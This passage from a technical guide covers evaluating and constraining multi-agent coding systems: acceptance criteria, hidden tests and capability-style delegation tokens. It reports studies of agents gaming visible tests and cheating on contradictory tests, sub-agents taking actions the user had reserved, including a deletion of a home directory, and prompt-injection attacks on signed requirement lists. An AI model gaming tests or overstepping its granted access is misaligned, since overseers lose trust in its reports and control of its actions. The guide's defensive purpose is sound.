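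An operator can estimate the overlap more directly by planting known faults in a correct program, as Sion and April did, and showing them to both reviewers. If each reviewer misses 10 of 50 faults, they should both miss about 2 by chance. If they both miss 6, their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Fifty faults give only a rough estimate, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, but the operator still learns more from this test than from the models' names.

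### Judging work that has no test

Often no test can settle a disagreement between reviewers about a research plan. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten researchers in the field scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, reporting strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points out of five above the other. Scores from researchers who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

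The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs, and the others scored as low as about 41%. That is too few pairs to distinguish any of them from a coin toss. Baig and colleagues found two main causes of the errors. Swapping the order of the proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that neatly answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals had been written for the same question. An evaluator with this bias would choose a plan that echoes the brief over a better plan that doesn't.

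More reasoning raised Fable 5 from 48% to 60% but did not reliably help the other models. General ability did not predict scores either. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. In the November 2026 newsletter issue *AI #195*, Zvi reports that scores decline over time once a shortcut is removed, and that OpenAI's models fall below chance. Zvi suggests that the models may just have a different research philosophy from the people who wrote the labels, which is possible when the only answer key is expert opinion.

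The human baseline is weaker than the 77% suggests. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter pointed out that the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. One author replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another commenter estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

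TASTE therefore supports using two people who score separately, state their confidence and then talk, more than using one expert. A model's opinion on a research plan is useful advice, but it should not decide the verdict. The export feature mostly avoids this problem because its 12 criteria are checkable, though deciding whether the customer needed an export at all still requires judgment.

### The case against a separate evaluator

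Some jobs don't need an evaluator. Anthropic's experience suggests that checking work the model already does well mostly adds delay and expense. An evaluator can also reject correct work, and a worker that acts on a false complaint may break something that was fine. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports systematic "overcorrection" when models judge whether code meets its requirements. Adding a second reviewer increases false rejections if either reviewer can reject the work. If each wrongly rejects 10% of correct candidates, independently of the other, together they reject 19%.

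An evaluator with the same blind spots as the worker adds little protection, and its approval may lead people to check less carefully, much as the teams in Srinivasan and colleagues' study left problems to one another. The operator might benefit more from spending the money on a better worker. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding their answers in sources, not from consensus.

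These are good reasons to drop the evaluator from small, routine jobs, but they are weaker when a mistake would have serious consequences. Only independent checks can show the operator that a model does a task reliably, so even a routine job needs them on a sample of runs, perhaps one in twenty. The operator should also repeat the comparison whenever the model changes, as Anthropic did. A good record at writing code is weak evidence that the orchestrator has understood an unusual request.

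### Choosing by the cost of a false accept

Under the rule in the UT Austin slides, a reviewer is worth using if the chance that it finds something the others missed, multiplied by the cost of missing it, is greater than the cost of the review. The cost of the review should include the time lost to false rejects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate in ten still has a serious fault after passing the fixed tests. A fresh session of the same model finds 40% of these faults and costs $5 per candidate. A different model finds 60% and costs $10. If a person also reviews each candidate, they find half of the faults the different model missed, at a cost of $150. The fresh session finds a fault in 4% of candidates, so it is worth using when accepting a faulty candidate costs more than $5 ÷ 0.04 = $125. The different model finds faults in another 2% of candidates for an extra $5, so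 it is the better choice above $250. The person also finds faults in another 2%, but for $150, so adding them is worthwhile above $7,500.

An operator with real figures will get different thresholds, but usually in the same order.

| Evaluator | Use it when a false accept would be | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | Cheap and easy to undo | Misses anything nobody wrote down |
| Fresh session of the same model | A nuisance that costs some rework | Repeats the model's usual mistakes |
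| Another model, from a different developer | Expensive but recoverable | Shares some errors with other strong models |
| Person | Severe or irreversible | Slow, and careless when overloaded |

Fixed tests belong at every level, provided somebody has checked them before work starts, because they take little compute and argument can't change their results. A person is also the right choice at lower stakes if the criterion is a matter of taste or the request is ambiguous. A fresh session or another model should get the original request from the operator and be able to run the candidate. Otherwise, it is only rereading the orchestrator's summary. The rule also assumes one submission per candidate, since a worker that can keep resubmitting has more chances to get a fault past the evaluator.

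Leaking every customer's records would be severe and irreversible, so the export's permission check needs everything in the table except the fresh session. Fixed tests cover the criteria that can be written as rules. A model from another developer logs in as various kinds of user and tries to get the file. A person asks the customer who counts as authorised, and approves the result. If a later change only alters the colour of the export button, the fixed tests are enough.

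## Decomposing the task and fixing the acceptance criteria

The evaluator needs its criteria before the orchestrator hands out any work, because a plan that leaves out part of the request leads to tickets that leave it out too. The procedure runs in this order:

1. The operator sends the customer's original request to the evaluator and to the orchestrator separately.
2. The evaluator writes the acceptance criteria from that request.
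3. The orchestrator proposes subtasks and their dependencies.
4. The evaluator checks a coverage table, which maps every criterion to a ticket or to a test of the whole system.
5. The evaluator writes the tests and tries them on solutions already known to be right or wrong.
6. The operator records a digest of the criteria and tests, and the orchestrator then issues the tickets.

Steps 2 and 5 have fairly good experimental support. The order as a whole is engineering judgment.

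### Writing criteria from the original request

An orchestrator's summary can mention everything in a request and still turn an obligation into a suggestion. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this on invented office tasks, such as sending a vendor summary that still lacked a security approval. In each of 1,296 runs, a reviewing model first identified the obstacle correctly. A model then passed the finding on as a summary, plan or note, and another model chose an action without seeing the full policy. When the note carried the finding in full, no model took a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of notes had lost or weakened the restriction, and models took the forbidden action in 31.9% of runs. When the note left the issue for someone else to settle, models took the forbidden action in 60.8% of runs.

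These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because Sun and colleagues counted a note as weakened if it dropped details such as who could give the approval, and the acting model had to treat the note as authoritative. But restoring the full finding to a set of damaged notes cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero, which is good evidence that the notes' wording caused those actions.

Orchestrators also leave out simple details. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator builds AI applications with the help of sub-agents. In 29 of 292 builds, it failed to pass on information it had. One tool for reviewing contracts never read the contract because the orchestrator had left out the name of the field that held the file.

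The evaluator therefore writes the criteria from the request, unlike Anthropic's evaluator, which negotiated them with the agents it would judge. Each criterion has two parts, a quotation from the request and a check. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, with a program that drops any item whose quotation does not appear in the request. That removes invented requirements but cannot find omitted ones, so the evaluator can also go through the request sentence by sentence and note which criterion covers each.

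*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends writing the check in "Given-When-Then" form, which states a starting situation, an action and a required result. In its example, a customer has paid, the same refund request arrives more than once, and the system must refund the money exactly once. The test sends the request twice and checks that the ledger has a single entry. One criterion for the CSV export could read: *given* a logged-in customer who is not on the list of authorised users, *when* they open the download address, *then* they get an error and no file.

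That criterion assumes a list exists. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) separates facts, assumptions and preferences from decisions, which need someone with the authority to make them. The evaluator's reading of "authorised" is an assumption until the operator asks the customer and records the answer. The orchestrator should get the answer too. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents clarify vague requests, hides its assessment questions from the agent writing the code, because a question can reveal a missing requirement. That makes sense for measuring an agent, but an operator wants the missing requirement revealed.

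Criteria that need a reviewer's judgment should be narrow. For a research report, *DelegateEval* (2026) suggests judging separately whether the report answers the client's questions, supports its claims with sources and defines its statistics consistently. A reviewer asked only whether the report is good has much more room to be generous.

Existing code is a poor source of criteria for new work. *From Code to Requirements* (2026) treats test evidence as the truth when sources conflict, which suits its purpose of documenting the rules in an old system. But tests written from faulty code can preserve the fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) planted faults in three Python projects and found that a substantial fraction of the generated tests required the faulty behavior. In one case the fault reversed a check and the generated test expected the resulting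 error, so fixing the code would have made the test fail.

### Proposing the plan

The orchestrator splits the job, and each part should have a result that somebody can check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) requires this through "contract-first decomposition", which means that an agent delegates a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. It also helps to split the task before looking at which workers are free, as the planner in Wu and Lu's *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) does. They separate these steps because it is otherwise hard to tell in training whether a run failed because of the split or because of how the workers collaborated. An evaluator faces the same difficulty when a job is rejected.

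The plan also records dependencies. In the export example, the download endpoint needs the database query and the permission check. If two tickets depend on each other, neither can start. *HTN-Orchestrate* checks every proposed split for circular dependencies and for whether the parts cover the parent task, and its planner revises the split if either check fails. The planner also splits a later subtask only after it has the results that subtask depends on. An evaluator can allow this because only the criteria need to be fixed in advance. The plan can change as long as the coverage table stays complete.

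How well models plan depends heavily on the task. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems, 50 for each of eight tasks. The orchestrator could not use tools or solve problems itself, so it had to create sub-agents, choose a model for each and combine their results. GPT-5.4 did best on six tasks and had the highest average, 50.5 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 43.5, and Qwen3-30b-a3b came last with 25.2. GPT-5.4 scored 87.8 on downloading a specified set of files, but no model scored above 11 on tracing the cause of a software failure or on a treasure hunt with two kinds of helper. Newer models may well do better.

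Gao and colleagues also had a model read the logs and score the orchestrators on decomposing, delegating and aggregating (combining the sub-agents' results), regardless of whether the final answer was right. Aggregating got the lowest scores. One person scored 50 runs per task on the same scales, and the correlation with the model's scores was 0.79 for decomposing, 0.77 for delegating and 0.73 for aggregating. The model and the person therefore broadly agreed on which runs were better, but they may have disagreed about which were good enough. Only one person scored the runs, so it is unknown how closely two people would have agreed. These results are a reason to let the orchestrator propose the plan and to spend more of the evaluator's time testing the combined result.

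### The coverage table and the missing criterion

Suppose the customer's request also says that every download must appear in the audit log, the application's record of who did what. The 12 criteria then map onto the three tickets like this:

| Criteria | Ticket | Whole-system test |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4: the file has the right records and columns | Database query | Compare a downloaded file with known records |
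| 5–8: the file is in a usable format and arrives within the time limit | Download endpoint | Download a large file and open it |
| 9–11: authorised users get the file, other customers and visitors do not | Permission check | Request the file as each kind of user |
| 12: every download adds an audit log entry | None | None |

The tickets cover eleven criteria but not the audit log. The job could therefore fail even if all three workers completed their tickets exactly as written and the orchestrator correctly reported that every ticket had passed.

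A whole-system test for criterion 12 would expose the gap only at the end, when the log entry would still not be built. A criterion can go without a ticket only if it describes something the parts produce together, such as the total time a download takes. A worker has to write code for the audit log, so the evaluator sends the plan back, and the orchestrator either adds logging to the endpoint's ticket or issues a fourth ticket.

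A simple program can find an empty cell in the table but can't check whether a filled one is accurate, since the orchestrator could write "download endpoint" beside criterion 12 without changing the ticket. The evaluator therefore has to read the tickets for missing or misdirected instructions, which are common. In one team structure tested in *PerspectiveGap* (2026), 27 models writing instructions for other agents left out two handoff instructions 8% to 10% of the time on average, and sent them to a role that should not have had them about a quarter of the time.

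The table also helps identify unnecessary tickets. If no criterion depends on a ticket, that ticket probably adds work and access that the job can do without. Some criteria apply across several parts of the job. For example, *DelegateEval* requires a report and its presentation to use the same figures. Similarly, the export's help page should list the same columns as the file.

### What workers can see

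Workers should see every criterion that applies to their ticket, because they cannot reliably meet a requirement they haven't been given. They should not see the tests, because a worker with the exact inputs can write code that handles those inputs and little else.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could run visible tests, which checked each feature on its own. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that only recognised the test inputs.

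Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as gaming, which seems too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of cheating, since an honest worker can fail to make two features work together. The evaluator should reject the candidate either way, but it needs more evidence before accusing the worker of gaming.

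*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolated the cheating by giving agents tests that contradicted their written instructions, so agents could pass only by breaking the instructions. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of one such set. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but lowered scores on the ordinary, solvable version of the tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped agents from altering the tests, though agents could still write code to fit the tests instead of the instructions. These are older models and the rates have surely changed, but the trade-off applies to any worker that learns from tests.

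*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that models' pass rates on the next feature rose by 4 to 5 percentage points when they could see the tests for features already in the code. The tests protected existing behaviour and also guided the models by revealing names and conventions that the next feature would need. Stating those names in the ticket recovers part of the benefit without showing any tests.

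| What workers can see | Guidance | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria only | Weakest, with names and formats left to guesswork | Strongest |
| Criteria, exact names and formats, and a few read-only sample tests | Most of what they need | Strong, because most inputs stay hidden |
| All tests, read-only | Full | Weak, because code can be fitted to them |
| All tests, with permission to change them | Full | None |

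The second row is usually the best choice. In the export example, the worker on the permission check would see the criteria, the error message format and a sample test in which a logged-out visitor requests the file. The hidden tests would use other people, such as a customer of another company and an employee who lost access that morning. Hidden tests can vary the inputs but must not introduce new rules, or the evaluator will reject work for missing something nobody asked for.

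### Testing the tests

Tests can be wrong, so the evaluator checks them before work begins by running them on solutions whose results should be known. The untouched baseline and plausible wrong solutions must fail, and a known good solution must pass.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, built 61 tasks this way, with requirements that arrive in stages. One author writes the tests and another writes a reference solution, both from the same specification but in separate workspaces, so that the tests don't simply copy the solution. The tests for each new requirement must fail on the previous stage and pass on the new stage and all later ones, except for tests of behaviour that already worked, which must pass throughout. *Relic* (2026) similarly runs each test on the starting code and on the reference solution, then keeps the tests fixed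 while the agents work.

Prohibitions need particular care because a test for one can pass before anyone has written any code. The baseline has no export, for example, so an unauthorised user already gets no file. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, found this flaw in a published customer-service benchmark, where doing nothing earned full marks on 23 of 146 tasks. The remedy is to pass the export only if an authorised user gets the file and an unauthorised one doesn't.

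A test that rejects the baseline and accepts the good solution may still accept bad ones. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) therefore has a model write wrong fixes on purpose, including fixes that hide the symptom, solve half the problem, work only for particular inputs or put some other behaviour in place of the right one. For the export, the evaluator could try these:

- A login check that lets every customer in.
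- An endpoint that never calls the permission check.
- A permission check that refuses only the visitor in the sample test.
- An audit log entry that leaves out the user's name.

Each incorrect solution should fail at least one test. The evaluator should also try a correct solution written differently, because a test that rejects it is too strict. The evaluator should run the tests more than once. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) runs every new test twice on code known to be correct, and rejects a test file that passes the first time and fails the second.

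The known good solution takes the most work, because the export doesn't exist yet. A separate session can write a crude, slow version from the criteria, using a handful of made-up records, but the workers must not see it. For a very small job, even this may take as much work as the job itself. The evaluator could then check its tests against a few responses written by hand instead.

### When a model writes the tests

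Veritas, the system built by Zhang and colleagues, shows how far to trust tests that a model writes without a known good solution. It gives a coding agent the task and its starting environment and asks for a verifier, a program that passes or fails later attempts. The agent sees no reference solution and no attempts. Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent:

- A statement of exactly what evidence the verifier will have when it runs.
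- A searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations, for use when the verifier can read what the agent did and said.
- Nine principles for writing verifiers, such as accepting correct work that takes an unexpected form.

When the system's final state can answer a question, the verifier must rely on that state and ignore the agent's account, because an agent can easily write that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't. For the same reason, the test for criterion 12 should read the audit log, not a worker's report about it.

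Veritas records a digest of every input to this process. Once the verifier exists, a separate step called a probe runs it. If the verifier crashes or accepts something known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it. Veritas keeps the new version only if it passes the probe. On the customer-service tasks, the probe only confirms that the verifier file exists and loads.

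Zhang and colleagues compared the verifiers' decisions with those of the benchmarks' official tests, after removing official decisions they had found to be faulty. They scored agreement as 1 if perfect and 0 if no better than chance, and counted missing decisions as errors. When every system used the same model, Veritas scored from 0.465 to 0.787 on four benchmarks, 0.03 to 0.08 above the best of seven ordinary coding tools on each. That lead is not very reliable, since two runs of one of those tools differed by 0.083. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's own coding tool scored higher than Veritas on all three of these benchmarks that had enough verifiers to compare.

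For an evaluator, the kind of error matters more than the ranking. On Terminal-Bench, the verifiers from Veritas rejected 97% of empty attempts and 89% of damaged solutions, but accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions. Adding checks can increase these false rejections. When Zhang and colleagues removed the nine principles, the agent wrote more checks for the customer-service tasks and rejected more correct work, and agreement fell from 0.787 to 0.250.

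The probe has only wrong work to test a verifier on, so it cannot detect a verifier that is too strict. An evaluator with a known good solution can, which is the best reason to use one. A model can still draft the tests, but no test should count towards a verdict until the known good solution has passed it.

### Freezing the criteria and changing them later

Once the tests have passed these trials, the operator records a digest of the original request, the criteria, the coverage table and the tests. The operator must keep this digest where the orchestrator and the workers cannot change it, or one of them could replace both the criteria and the digest. The digest of the hidden tests can be public, because it shows that the tests have stayed the same without showing what they are.

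Freezing a list of acceptance criteria does not correct errors already in it. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the orchestrator extracted the requirements, and a program signed the list and checked the final decision against it. With the small model Qwen3-8B, signed lists cut the share of attacked runs that broke a requirement from 69.4% to 9.0%, and replacing the model's list with a correct one eliminated the remaining violations. But one hostile line inserted before signing raised the share from 14.6% to 37.5%, and with another small model from 16.7% to 97.2%. In all of those failures, the list was already corrupt when the program signed it. An automatic check before signing blocked all these attacks, but it also refused 11% to 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model. For an important job, a second person or model should therefore compare the criteria with the request before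 the operator freezes them.

Freezing the acceptance criteria should still allow changes, with a record of each one, because customers learn things as they go. Feng and colleagues gave 12 models the same tasks in different ways. The models completed 40.3% when they got all the requirements at once, 51.6% when the requirements came one at a time, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures along the way. Some of the improvement must come from the extra turns, but 85 of the 147 groups of requirements that arrived later depended on information or discoveries that were not available earlier.

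Anyone may ask to change a criterion, including a worker that finds it impossible to meet. Zhong and colleagues found that giving GPT-5 a way to stop and report a faulty test cut its cheating from 54% to 9%, although the same option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. The operator decides whether to make the change, and asks the customer first if it affects what the customer will get. The evaluator then writes the new criterion and puts its tests through the same trials, and the operator records a new digest before anyone judges a candidate by the new criterion. Chen and colleagues likewise froze every amendment to their protocol before the runs it governed.

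The record of a change should give the reason, the person or agent who requested it, and whether they already knew that a candidate had failed. A request to relax a criterion just after a failure needs closer scrutiny, though it may be reasonable. The evaluator can repair a faulty test without consulting the customer if the criterion still means the same thing, but the repaired test still needs the trials and a new digest.

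Each verdict includes the digests of the criteria and the candidate. If either changes, any final acceptance is no longer valid and the evaluator reruns all the tests. Rerunning only the new test would be risky. In the study by Feng and colleagues, 11.4% of requirements that had already passed failed at a later check, and 20.9% of successful repairs left some other stated requirement unmet.

The coverage table shows which verdicts on single artifacts lapse when a criterion changes. Suppose the customer decides halfway through that support staff may download the file too. Criterion 9 changes, so the verdict on the permission check lapses, and so does any result from requesting the file as each kind of user. The verdict on the database query stands if its patch and its own four criteria haven't changed.

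## Delegating with least-privilege tickets

Once the operator has frozen the criteria, the orchestrator can issue a ticket to each worker. The ticket limits the damage a worker can do if it misunderstands its task.

### What a ticket contains

The ticket for the download endpoint could look like this, with invented names and shortened digests. It includes the audit log, which the orchestrator left out of its first plan.

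| Field | Ticket for the download endpoint |
|---|---|
| Objective | Build the address where an authorised user downloads the CSV export. Call the permission check before reading any records, and add an audit log entry for every download |
| Inputs, by digest | Baseline commit 7c1e…, database query patch 52ab…, permission check patch e09d…, made-up records 3f68… |
| Readable paths | `src/export/`, `src/auth/`, `src/audit/`, `tests/samples/` |
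| Writable paths | `src/export/endpoint/` |
| Tools, with limits on arguments | Read files (readable paths), write files (writable path), run tests (sample tests only, 10 minutes at most) |
| Network destinations | Test database |
| Budget | $8 |
| Expiry | 14:00, two hours after issue |
| Further delegation | One level, within this ticket's limits |
| Required outputs | One patch, with its digest and the sample test results |
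| Criteria | 5–12 in the frozen list, digest a94c… |

A program can enforce the paths, tools, destinations, budget, expiry and delegation limit while the worker runs, but it can't enforce the objective this way. The orchestrator therefore checks that the required outputs are present when the worker returns them, and the evaluator tests them against the criteria. Criteria 9–11 cover who may download the file, which the permission check mainly handles, but they appear here too because the endpoint has to call that check.

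The tools need limits on their arguments because allowing a tool by name alone can grant too much access. A worker with a general command line could do almost anything its account allows. This ticket instead offers a tool that runs one set of tests.

Listing the inputs by digest records exactly what the worker received and discourages the orchestrator from pasting extra material into the brief. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, describes how access can spread when nobody spells it out. In its example, a finance assistant asks another agent to summarise customer transactions, and the second agent works on records that no policy let it see, because the request in effect gave it the assistant's own access.

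This list of fields is engineering judgment. The rule for filling them in is much older.

### The narrowing rule

A ticket can grant only access that its issuer already has. If *C* stands for the set of tool calls that an agent may make, including their arguments, the rule is:

*C*(child) ⊆ *C*(parent)

Suppose the operator has given the orchestrator the access in the first column below. The endpoint ticket stays within that access, but the request in the last column exceeds it.

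| | Orchestrator has | Endpoint ticket | Refused request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | {read, write, run tests} | {read, write, run tests} | {read, write, run tests} |
| Writable folders | {query, endpoint, permission check, help page} | {endpoint} | {endpoint} |
| Destinations | {test database} | {test database} | {test database, outside file host} |
| Budget | $30 | $8 | $8 |
| Expiry | 18:00 | 14:00 | 14:00 |

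The request is refused because of the extra destination, even though it is narrower than the orchestrator's access in three rows. *DelegateGuard* (2026) has a similar example, in which an orchestrator summarises a confidential contract and may send text only to the user or to internal systems. The orchestrator can create a formatting agent that sends text to the user. If it tries to let that agent send text to an outside web address as well, the system refuses before the agent receives anything.

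An orchestrator that needs the file host must ask the operator for access. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, likewise requires a new grant from an independent authority when an agent needs more access than its parent has.

Budgets need an extra check because several tickets can draw on the same money. Three $12 tickets each fit within the orchestrator's $30, but together they total $36. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore compares the combined budget of all running tickets with what the parent has left. The program also has to update that total in one indivisible step, or it could allot the last $12 to two tickets issued at the same moment.

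A child must keep all of its parent's prohibitions and may add more, the reverse of the rule for permissions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) also prohibits certain combinations of permitted actions. For example, an agent that may read confidential documents and send outside email can leak the documents without violating either permission. The system tracks what has happened in a session and blocks the email once the agent has read a confidential document.

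Muruaga tested this by inserting an attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted. The success rate of data theft on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, fell from 75–100% to zero in all four domains. The agents' completion rate on their real tasks also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The method stops only the combinations that someone has listed.

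### Why a prompt cannot enforce the rule

If an orchestrator relies only on an instruction to keep the worker from editing outside the endpoint folder, the worker might forget the instruction, misread it or follow a conflicting one in a file it opens. The orchestrator might also leave the instruction out.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often limits stated in words fail when nobody is attacking the system. In each of its 600 office tasks, the user asked for preparation but reserved some actions, for example asking for a batch of vendor payments to be prepared but not issued. Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and groups of equal agents did so in 0.7%. Under a hierarchy of supervisors the rate was 11.7%, and it rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. The hierarchies also finished more tasks, 97.1% against about 86% for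 the other arrangements, which is a reason not to simply avoid them.

More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. Careful workers can hide this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol often dropped the user's restriction when it led a team, but all-Sol teams in a hierarchy took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol led cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano workers, the rate was 24.9%. Operators who test the lead model alone would miss this, and pairing a strong orchestrator with cheap workers is a common way to save money.

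Xu and colleagues also describe a July 2026 incident in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project folder and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent that had full access to the file system, although the request had never authorised that access.

The remedy is to put an enforcement program between the worker and its tools. The worker proposes a call, and the program compares the tool, arguments, time and spending with the ticket. If the ticket allows all of them, the program makes the call using a credential that the worker never sees. The operator has to isolate the worker's workspace so that the worker has no other route to the files or the network.

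*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) found that three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, restrict nothing by default, which leaves the developer to add restrictions. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, provides part of what is needed but doesn't narrow access when one agent delegates to another. Some products do restrict sub-agents, though not always where it matters most. *AuthorityLens* (2026) found that in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, a sub-agent started in build mode could not delegate further but kept its ordinary permission to edit files.

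Dantuluri and Sundi built an enforcement program of about 160 lines and simulated 2,000 delegations in a system with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent could reach all 8,100 if it shared its parent's credential, but only 1.5 on average with the program in place. Both work for a company that sells this kind of protection, and the result follows almost by definition, since the program allows only what the ticket lists. The timing result is more useful, since each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to answer.

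### From capabilities to agent tokens

In a 1966 paper, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder later described. In a capability system, a program can pass on a weaker version of its access but never a stronger one.

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* shows what can go wrong without least-privilege tickets. Hardy's example was a compiler with permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. A user asked it to save debugging output and gave the name of the billing file in that folder. The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills. A worker with standing access to every customer's records could make the same mistake if somebody names the wrong customer. With capabilities, the request must include permission for the file it names.

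In 2014 Arnar Birgisson and colleagues published macaroons, which are web credentials that any holder can restrict further. Each new restriction goes into the calculation of the next signature, so a later holder can't remove it. However, the IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) points out that every program that checks a macaroon needs the secret used to create it, so that program could also forge one.

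Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, avoids this by using pairs of keys. A private key signs a token and a public key checks the signature, so the checker can't create tokens of its own. The document is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It extends OAuth, the usual way to give one application limited access to another, and works in four steps:

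1. The orchestrator sends its public key to the operator's authorization server and asks for certain access. If the server agrees, it signs a root token containing that key, the permitted tools, limits on their arguments, an expiry time and a maximum depth.
2. To delegate, the orchestrator writes a child token without contacting the server. It keeps or tightens every limit, adds the worker's public key and a digest of the root token, and signs the result with its own private key.
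3. For each tool call, the worker sends the enforcement program the whole chain of tokens and a signed statement of the tool and arguments it wants to use.
4. The program checks the root token against the operator's public key. At each later link it checks the signature, digest, depth, expiry and narrowing. It then checks that the last token permits the call and that the worker signed the statement. If any check fails, it refuses the call.

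In the draft's example, a root token lasts an hour and lets its holder read two quarterly reports and search an index. The child token lasts 30 minutes and lets its holder read one of the reports but not search the index. The digest in step 2 ties the child token to one parent. Without it, an agent holding tokens for two similar jobs could pass off work done under one as work done under the other.

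A token's depth is the number of handoffs that led to it. In the export job, the orchestrator's token has depth 0, the endpoint worker's has depth 1, and a helper's would have depth 2. A holder may lower the maximum depth but not raise it. Niyikiza limits depth because every handoff adds another agent whose choices affect the result. A child token also can't expire after its parent. The draft suggests a maximum lifetime of 90 days for any token. In practice it recommends much shorter lifetimes, about as long as the job for a root token and about as long as one tool call for the last token in the chain.

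These tokens can't express everything in the ticket. They don't limit how often or in what order a worker uses tools, so the budget needs a separate counter. Folder limits are also awkward, because the built-in rules cover only exact values, lists and ranges. The draft includes a folder rule only as an example of a possible extension, so a strict implementation would have to list every file in `src/export/endpoint/`.

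The narrowing rule also means that an orchestrator must have permission to edit the endpoint before it can give that permission to a worker, so it could skip the worker and edit the code itself. In the first version, from March 2026, Niyikiza prevented this by using separate tokens for delegating and for using tools, and required different keys for them. The June version only recommends separate keys. An operator can restore the stricter rule by having the enforcement program refuse any editing call signed with the orchestrator's key.

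The draft is an individual submission to the IETF, not a standard, and it expires on 17 December 2026 unless Niyikiza renews it. When announcing the June version, Niyikiza asked whether the OAuth working group considered the problem within its scope. The only implementation the draft lists comes from Tenuo, Niyikiza's company. *Agent Delegation Chain*, a separate draft from September, takes the same approach and says the two should converge. An operator can safely borrow the design, but should expect the details to change.

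### What remains open

*Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a report from an industry group called the Decentralized Identity Foundation, compares seven other specifications that agents could use for delegation. The foundation's working group agreed on the report in November 2026, but its steering committee had not yet approved it. Under the report's seven requirements, a system should identify who is responsible, resist confused deputies, express policies, support several handoffs, work between organisations, allow revocation and let agents pass on part of their access. None of the specifications fully meets all seven requirements. The report lists five gaps, which affect the export job to different degrees.

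| Gap | Effect on the export job |
|---|---|
| No shared vocabulary for restrictions such as time windows | The operator has to define the ticket's fields and write the program that reads them |
| No way to state a wish that the system records but doesn't enforce | "Prefer small changes" can only go in the objective |
| Weak links between an agent and the person responsible for it | The operator has to record who started the job |
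| No reliable revocation without a network connection | The enforcement program has to stay reachable |
| No agreed way for organisations to exchange policies | None, unless a worker belongs to another company |

Zagidulin and Caballero deliberately leave out a rule against further delegation, although people often ask for one. A worker can always pass requests along for another agent or share its key, so a ban only hides the delegation. The endpoint ticket therefore allows one more level of delegation, which is visible to the program. They also recommend keeping keys outside the agent, in a simpler component that signs for it, because a clever prompt may get the agent to reveal them.

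AAuth, one of the specifications in the report, doesn't apply the narrowing rule when one agent calls another that has its own grant. Instead, a server judges each request against the purpose of the whole job, which AAuth's designer considers more flexible. That could help when an early agent can't foresee what a later one will need. But a program can check a subset exactly, whereas judging purpose again requires the kind of interpretation that let the login check through. In the export job, the narrowing rule should be the default, and the operator should decide the exceptions.

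### Who checks each ticket

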